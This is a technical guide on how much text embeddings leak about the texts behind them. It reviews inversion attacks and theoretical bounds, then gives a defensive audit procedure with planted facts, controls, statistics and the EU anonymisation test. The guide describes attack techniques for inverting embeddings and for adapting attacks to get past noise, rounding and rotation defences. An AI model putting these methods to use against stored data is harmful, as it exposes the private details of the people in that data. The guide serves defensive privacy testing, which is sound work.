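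The theorem does not by itself make a vector easy to invert. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also gives different texts different codes in practice, but the only way to recover a text from its code is to guess texts and hash each guess. Trying every text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take $32{,}000^{10}$ attempts.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search but needs the model's vectors at every token. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one produces that vector, then does the same for the second token, and so on. Ten tokens take at most 320,000 attempts. SIPIT uses the model's internals to choose which tokens to try first, so in a test on the language model Mistral-7B it tried only about 60 candidates for each token, and it recovered every token.

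*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also studies an attacker who has one vector per token, whereas a stored embedding is a single vector for the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last vector alone determines the text in principle, but they leave recovering it efficiently to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover encoders with other designs, such as GTR-base, although a similar proof might work for some of them. For stored embeddings, the result mainly means that a correct guess would be unmistakable. The evidence that attackers can find the correct guess comes from experiments such as those with vec2text.

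### Theorems that limit the attacker

Liang and colleagues proved privacy theorems only for the count of matching positions. Because a count between 0 and 200 carries less than 8 bits, they could also prove that one form of their guarantee holds over many repeated releases. An embedding is thousands of times larger, and no comparable theorem covers it.

The closest result for neural encoders is a lower bound on the error of any attacker's reconstruction. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) improves an earlier bound of this kind for encoders that add noise. Both bounds use measures of how strongly the code reveals each direction of the input.

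Suppose there are two directions, with values of 100 and 0.01, and the attacker knows nothing about the input beforehand. The old bound on the average squared error is the number of directions divided by the sum of the values, $2/100.01$, or about 0.02, which would allow a nearly perfect reconstruction. The new bound is the average of the inverses, $(0.01 + 100)/2$, or about 50, because the second direction is almost lost.

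The new bound also applies to encoders without noise, but for them it is above zero only if the encoder ignores some direction of every input. Hwang and colleagues tested it on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The proof requires inputs that vary continuously, so they added slight noise to the images. Text consists of separate tokens, so the bound does not directly apply to text encoders. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reconstruction with a large squared error can still reveal sensitive facts.

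A stronger guarantee would have to make the codes of different inputs hard to tell apart. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that no useful encoding can do this. Kurilenko's experiments with noise fit this result, since search failed at noise levels far too low to hide which document a vector came from.

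## How to test an embedding model for leakage

No theorem limits how much an ordinary text embedding reveals, so a team that stores embeddings can only find out how much they leak by attacking them. Most of the work is preparing the test data and controls. The simplest attacks run in minutes, and only fully training an inversion model takes several GPUs for a few days.

### Step 1: Describe the attacker

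The team first lists what could leave its control and who might get it. Powar and Beresford (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 94 attacks on datasets and found that they could describe all of them as linkage, in the broad sense of combining the data with other information. The list should therefore also include other information the attacker could have, such as customers' names or a few of the original documents.

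| Attacker | What they hold | Can they query the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a database backup | All vectors, often with file names and dates | Yes, if the encoder is public or commercial |
| Company that hosts the database | The same, plus the vector of every search | Usually |
| Research partner | The vectors and labels the team sends | Depends on what the team reveals |
| User of the search service | Returned documents, perhaps with similarity scores | Only through the service |

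A team that keeps its encoder's name secret should still test against an attacker who knows it, because *Embedding Inference Attack* showed that search results alone can reveal it. If the encoder itself is private, the team can run the tests twice, once with query access and once without.

### Step 2: Build test data with planted facts

The test texts should resemble what users store. For instance, Elaasar and Lopes's result for health-related texts concerns short questions and is weak evidence about a clinic's letters. The team should also group the texts by length, for example 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, because exact recovery falls steeply as texts get longer.

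Each invented person in the data gets a few facts that appear nowhere in public, such as a made-up surname, a six-digit customer number, one of 20 possible ward names and an odd detail like a pet jackdaw. A program should pick the name, number and ward at random. A language model then can't have learned them in training, and the team knows how often a blind guess would be right: 1 in 20 for the ward and 1 in a million for the number. The rest of the text must not hint at these facts. If only notes about diabetes mention insulin, an attacker can guess the drug from the topic.

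*memaudit*, a tool that tests whether a language model has memorised its training data, inserts invented records, known as canaries, into that data and registers them in advance. An embedding team should likewise fix its list of planted facts and its scoring rules before the first attack, so that nobody can later choose ones that make the results look better.

Every invented person needs several texts, perhaps eight, for the linkage test. The team should divide the data by person, so that nobody in the test set also appears in the attack's training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution with pictures in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, keeping all questions about one picture in the same part of the data. They also searched for copies across the parts and found none. Without such a check, an attack can score well by memorising near-duplicates, which may have happened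 in Huang and colleagues' test on intensive-care notes.

### Step 3: Set the controls

The most important control is to run the same attack on a shuffled vector, meaning the embedding of a different test text of similar length. The score from this run is the prior-only baseline.

The benchmark by Li, Yang and colleagues shows how large this baseline can be. A language model answered questions about pictures, receiving only one embedding per picture. For one of the encoders, these were the scores:

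| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The right picture's embedding | 32.9% |
| Another picture's embedding | 21.1% |
| A vector of zeros | 20.3% |
| No vector, after training on text alone | 22.0% |

Only about 12 of the 33 points came from the embedding.

Three further controls help to interpret the scores:

- **Nearest public text.** The team finds the public text whose embedding is closest to the target's and scores it as if it were a reconstruction. An inversion attack that does no better has probably recovered only the topic.
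- **Random vectors.** No attack should recover a six-digit number from random numbers. If one does, the test texts have probably slipped into its training data.
- **A MinHash signature of the same texts.** This code is certain to leak, so a test that finds no leak in it is broken.

The MinHash control is useful because a formula gives the share of words that an attack should recover. The team treats each text as a set of words and computes its signature with 200 public hash functions. By the formula for the vehicle checkpoints, the probability that a given word has the lowest hash value under at least one function is over 99.9% in a text of 25 distinct words, 63% in one of 200 and 39% in one of 400. An attacker with a long list of candidate words should confirm about that share of the words in each text. The attack can only confirm words that it tries, so the list has to include the planted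 surnames, along with many unused ones.

This checks the data and the scoring, but not the neural attack. To check the attack, the team can first run the published vec2text models on GTR-base embeddings. These models recover over 90% of 32-token texts exactly, so if the team recovers far fewer, the setup probably has a mistake.

### Step 4: Attack, starting with the cheapest method

**Guess confirmation.** The team takes a stored note and writes 20 versions that differ in only one detail, such as the name of a drug. It embeds all 20 and picks the one closest to the stored vector. If each drug is equally likely, blind guessing is right 5% of the time.

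The result depends on how much of the note the attacker already knows. If the attacker has the exact wording apart from the drug, guessing the right drug reproduces the stored vector, so the attack succeeds against almost any encoder. Yassien Shaalan's *Embedding Leak Auditor* (2025), an open-source tool, includes a test with this weakness, which checks whether someone holding a text can find that text's own embedding in the database. This worked every time in the sample results, as it would for any encoder that gives different texts different vectors. The risk is real, but the test can't show which encoders leak more.

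A more informative version rewords the note before trying the drugs. Wording the attacker gets wrong now blurs the comparison, and some guesses are close to every note in the database. The team can correct for this by subtracting each guess's average similarity to the other notes. In this invented example, the true drug is metformin:

| Guess | Similarity to the stored note | Average similarity to other notes | Difference |
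|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Metformin | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Warfarin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

Without the correction, the attacker would choose insulin. A real attacker with the whole database can make the same correction, so the test should include it.

**Linkage.** The team splits each person's texts in half, as if they came from two databases, and checks whether vectors from the same person are unusually similar. It should run this test with and without the planted names, because a surname that appears in every note makes linkage easy.

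The attacker needs a similarity threshold above which two vectors count as a match. George and colleagues trained their matching method on one group of people, chose the threshold on a second and tested the method with that threshold on a third. If a team picks the threshold that works best on the test group, the rate of false matches will look lower than it would be among new people.

The same kind of test works for sensor data. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes one for embeddings of brain recordings from an encoder trained to recognise emotions. A classifier tries to tell which of 15 people a recording came from. It trains on two sessions per person and is tested on a third. Chance accuracy is about 7%. As a control, the test is repeated with the people's labels shuffled. If the classifier still scores well above chance, the score comes from a flaw in the setup.

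In an **attribute inference** test, the team trains a small classifier to predict a fact, such as a diagnosis, from some people's embeddings, then tests it on other people's. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that when an embedding is meant to reveal some things, comparing overall scores can hide a leak.

Suppose a clinic uses embeddings to sort notes by department, which the staff may know anyway. In department A, 90% of patients have a certain condition, and in department B, which is the same size, 10% do. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Knowing only the department gives a score of 0.90. A classifier that reads the embeddings scores 0.80 overall, but suppose it also scores 0.80 within each department, where knowing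 the department gives only 0.50. The classifier then reveals a lot about individual patients that their department doesn't, and only a separate test within each department would show this.

**Inversion.** The team can start with an attack that needs no training, such as Zero2Text, and look for planted facts in its output. If it finds them, the embeddings leak, and the more demanding attacks only show how much. Vec2text should come last, trained on texts that match the stored ones in length and, if possible, in subject. For each attack, the team should record the computing time, number of queries and cost, which matter for the legal question below.

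### Step 5: Score the planted facts

A reconstruction can score high on overall wording even when every name in it is wrong. The team should therefore score the planted facts on their own, counting the recovered names, numbers and rare details separately and breaking the counts down by text length.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses two such measures on hospital notes and on a collection with 27 types of personal data: how often the attack predicts a sensitive word correctly, and the probability that the attack's model gives to the right word. The second can reveal a leak that the first misses. If the model gives the right surname a probability of 20%, instead of the usual one in thousands, the embedding has leaked a great deal, even if the model prints a different name.

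*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses a probability comparison that a team could adapt. It hides some words of a sentence and compares the probabilities that the attack's model gives to the original words and to the words of a similar sentence. Repeating the comparison without the embedding separates what the embedding reveals from what the model could predict without it. For planted facts, a team would compare the probabilities of the true surname and of unused surnames from the same random list.

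The team should also check whether the attacker can tell which answers are right. Suppose an attack finds the right surname for 40 of 800 notes, or 5%. If the attacker can't distinguish these from the 760 wrong answers, they have learned little about any one person. But an attacker with query access to the model can embed each reconstruction and compare it with the stored vector. If only those 40 match almost perfectly, the attacker knows they are right, and those 40 people are exposed even though the attack succeeded on only 5% of the notes.

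### Step 6: Repeat the test after adding a protection

If the team adds noise, rounding or a secret rotation, it should repeat the attacks, assuming the attacker knows everything about the protection except any secret key. Seputis and colleagues found that noise and rounding both weakened vec2text, and they favoured rounding as the simpler defence. But they tested the ordinary vec2text attack, not one adapted to altered vectors.

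*Denoising-Aware Inversion* shows how an attacker might adapt, even with nothing but noisy vectors. The attack first trains a network to remove the noise, then inverts the result. Training normally requires clean examples to compare with, but a formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate can replace them. For a noisy number $y$, a cleaning rule $f$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the formula estimates the remaining squared error as

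$$(f(y) - y)^2 + 2\sigma^2 f'(y) - \sigma^2$$

where $f'(y)$ is how quickly the output changes with the input. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the noisy numbers have an average square of 5, and the rule multiplies each number by a constant $c$. The estimated error is then $5(1-c)^2 + 2c - 1$ on average. It is smallest at $c = 0.8$, where it falls to 0.8, compared with 1 if the attacker leaves the numbers alone. This is the best possible constant, and the attacker found it without seeing a single clean number. A neural network can learn far more detailed rules in the same way.

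| Protection | How the attacker adapts |
|---|---|
| Noise | Remove the noise first, or train the attack on noisy vectors |
| Rounding or truncation | Train on vectors altered in the same way |
| Secret rotation | Work out the rotation from known texts or from the shape of the data |
| Learned filter | Retrain the attack on the filter's output |
| Deleting an attribute's directions | Retrain the classifier, including a nonlinear one, and test it on new people |

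The last row matters because this protection is guaranteed to pass some tests. LEACE removes every linear trace of an attribute from a set of embeddings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear classifier must then do no better than chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so that result doesn't show whether the protection works for anyone else. The team should also measure search quality each time, to judge whether the protection is worth any loss in quality.

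### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of texts gives only an estimate. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ independent texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related texts exactly, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs.

Texts by the same person are not independent, which makes the margin wider. Suppose the 800 texts come from 100 people with eight texts each, and success on texts by the same person has a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of texts is 800 divided by $1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$, or about 258, and the margin grows to 6.1 points. A simpler way to get the right margin is to resample people from the test set many times with replacement, keeping each person's texts together, and measure how much the score varies.

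When the chance of guessing a fact is known, the team can work out in advance how many correct guesses would indicate a leak. Blind guessing among 20 wards gets about 40 of 800 right, give or take 12, so 45 would be consistent with chance, while 100 would be clear evidence of a leak. For six-digit numbers, the expected number of correct guesses is 0.0008, so a single correct one is nearly conclusive.

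A test with no successes in 800 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.4%. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of 800 failures in a row is $(1-r)^{800}$, which is 5% when $r$ is 0.37%. At that rate, the attack would succeed on about 3,700 notes in a database of a million. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives almost the same rate.

### How often a match is right

Linkage results are the easiest to misread, because the attacker compares the target with many people. Suppose a database holds the target and 10,000 others, and the attack detects the right person 60% of the time. The share of reported matches that are right depends mostly on how often it also accepts a stranger:

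| False-match rate | Right matches per search | Wrong matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.6 | 1 | 38% |
| 0.001% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |

Even at a false-match rate of 0.1%, a reported match is wrong about 94% of the time. The matches still help the attacker, who has narrowed 10,001 people to about 11 and can check them by other means. In practice a stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate, so the team should measure both rates at each threshold.

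These figures assume that the target is in the database. In a 1997 case that Powar and Beresford discuss, Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by comparing insurance data with a voter list. News coverage had shown that he was in hospital and that he voted, so he had to be in both. For most people, an attacker can't be sure that the target is in the data. If the chance is 50%, the 86% in the table falls to 75%. If it is 10%, the figure falls to about 38%.

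By the rule of 3, a team needs 300,000 comparisons between different people without a false match to support a false-match rate of at most 0.001%. Comparing about 780 people with one another gives that many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each person appears in many of them, so the team should use more people.

### What a success or a failure proves

If an attack clearly beats its controls, the embeddings leak at least as much as the attack recovers beyond those controls. This result applies to the kind of text and encoder the team tested, but a leak in one group of users shows that the embeddings are not safe by design.

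A failed attack does not set an upper limit on how much an embedding leaks. The 0.4% figure above applies only to one attack with one amount of training. In a preliminary study, Li, Yang and colleagues trained the model that reads the embeddings on different amounts of data, without changing the embeddings. It scored 31% with 25,000 conversations about pictures and 57% with all 738,000. With the full data but a training method that adjusts only a small part of the model, it scored 38%. Someone who stopped at 25,000 conversations would have missed nearly half of what the largest run recovered, and it is unclear whether even that run reached the limit.

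Only a proof can limit every attacker. One kind counts bits, as with FLoC's 15-bit cohort numbers. Differential privacy gives another. Suppose noise makes a text's embedding differentially private with $\varepsilon = 1$, which allows a factor of at most $e$ between any two texts. An attacker who thinks 20 wards equally likely can then raise the chance of naming the right one to at most

$$\frac{e}{e + 19} \approx 12.5\%$$

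from 5% without the embedding, however good the attack. At the noise levels that people use in practice, the same calculation gives a limit of almost exactly 100%.

### Published audit tools

The tools available now cover only parts of this procedure. *Embedding Leak Auditor* runs guess confirmation and a GPT-2 inversion, and can repeat them with noise or rounding. Its test texts are public news, medical abstracts and financial phrases, some of which GPT-2 may have seen in training. It has no linkage test or planted facts, and its documentation describes no attack on shuffled vectors. In one sample report, the risk is rated "HIGH" with a ROUGE-L of 13 out of 100. Random vectors scored about 7 to 10 in tests of other attacks, so guessing could account for most of that score.

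Walsh's *Announcing VectorLens* presents a commercial tool that scans stored vectors for personal data without the original texts. It runs on the user's own machine, so the vectors never reach the vendor, IronCore Labs. It supports five encoders, mainly for English, and the user has to know which encoder made the vectors. In a sample run it flagged 19,065 of 35,033 vectors, or 54%. Walsh does not report how often the tool flags harmless text. At a 5% rate, it would flag about 1,750 vectors in a database of this size with no personal data. A team can measure the rate by running the tool on embeddings of its own test texts, some with planted names and some without. IronCore also sells encryption for embeddings, so it benefits when the tool finds a problem.

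*Generative Embedding Benchmark* has the best controls, but it measures how useful an embedding is to a language model and has no tasks on recognising people or recovering private facts. It also leaves out questions that require reading strings of digits, which a privacy test needs, and keeps only questions that Gemini 3 Flash could answer from the picture. *memaudit* plants facts properly, but only to test what a language model remembers from its training.

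### The EU test for personal data

Test results also matter legally. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus*, a proposed set of changes to EU digital law, restates that deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, directly or indirectly. The GDPR's preamble, which Powar and Beresford quote, lists the relevant factors, including cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

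The cost of attacking an embedding is therefore part of the legal question. When an attack costs less than a cent per text, it is hard to argue that the expense makes it unlikely. A company that plans to keep vectors for ten years should also consider how attacks might improve in that time.

The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, explains the test in more detail in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts of patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients. But a company that only processes data for a client has to adopt the client's perspective. By this reasoning, a firm that hosts embeddings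 for a client who still has the original documents would be handling personal data, even if the firm could not invert any of the vectors.

The guidelines set three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis, especially of whether anyone could single out a person. The linkage and inference tests above address the last two criteria. A database with a separate vector for every text or person probably fails No Record Isolation.

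Organisations can apply the criteria in two ways. The contextual approach considers what each recipient could do, as the table of attackers in step 1 does. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients, which is easier but may classify some anonymous data as personal. Either way, an identification technique counts only if its results are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently. A match that is right 86% of the time probably meets that standard, while one that is right 6% of the time probably doesn't by itself but might if the attacker can check a list of 11 names.

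The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law may also change. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It wants to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but it still has to negotiate the final text.

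The legal test is less strict than a mathematical guarantee because it depends on what is reasonably likely. If well-designed attacks all fail, their failure can therefore support a claim that embeddings are anonymous, even though it doesn't prove an upper limit on the leak. The claim needs review whenever a better attack appears. Powar and Beresford argue that data protection in general should be treated as managing a risk that nobody can fully rule out.
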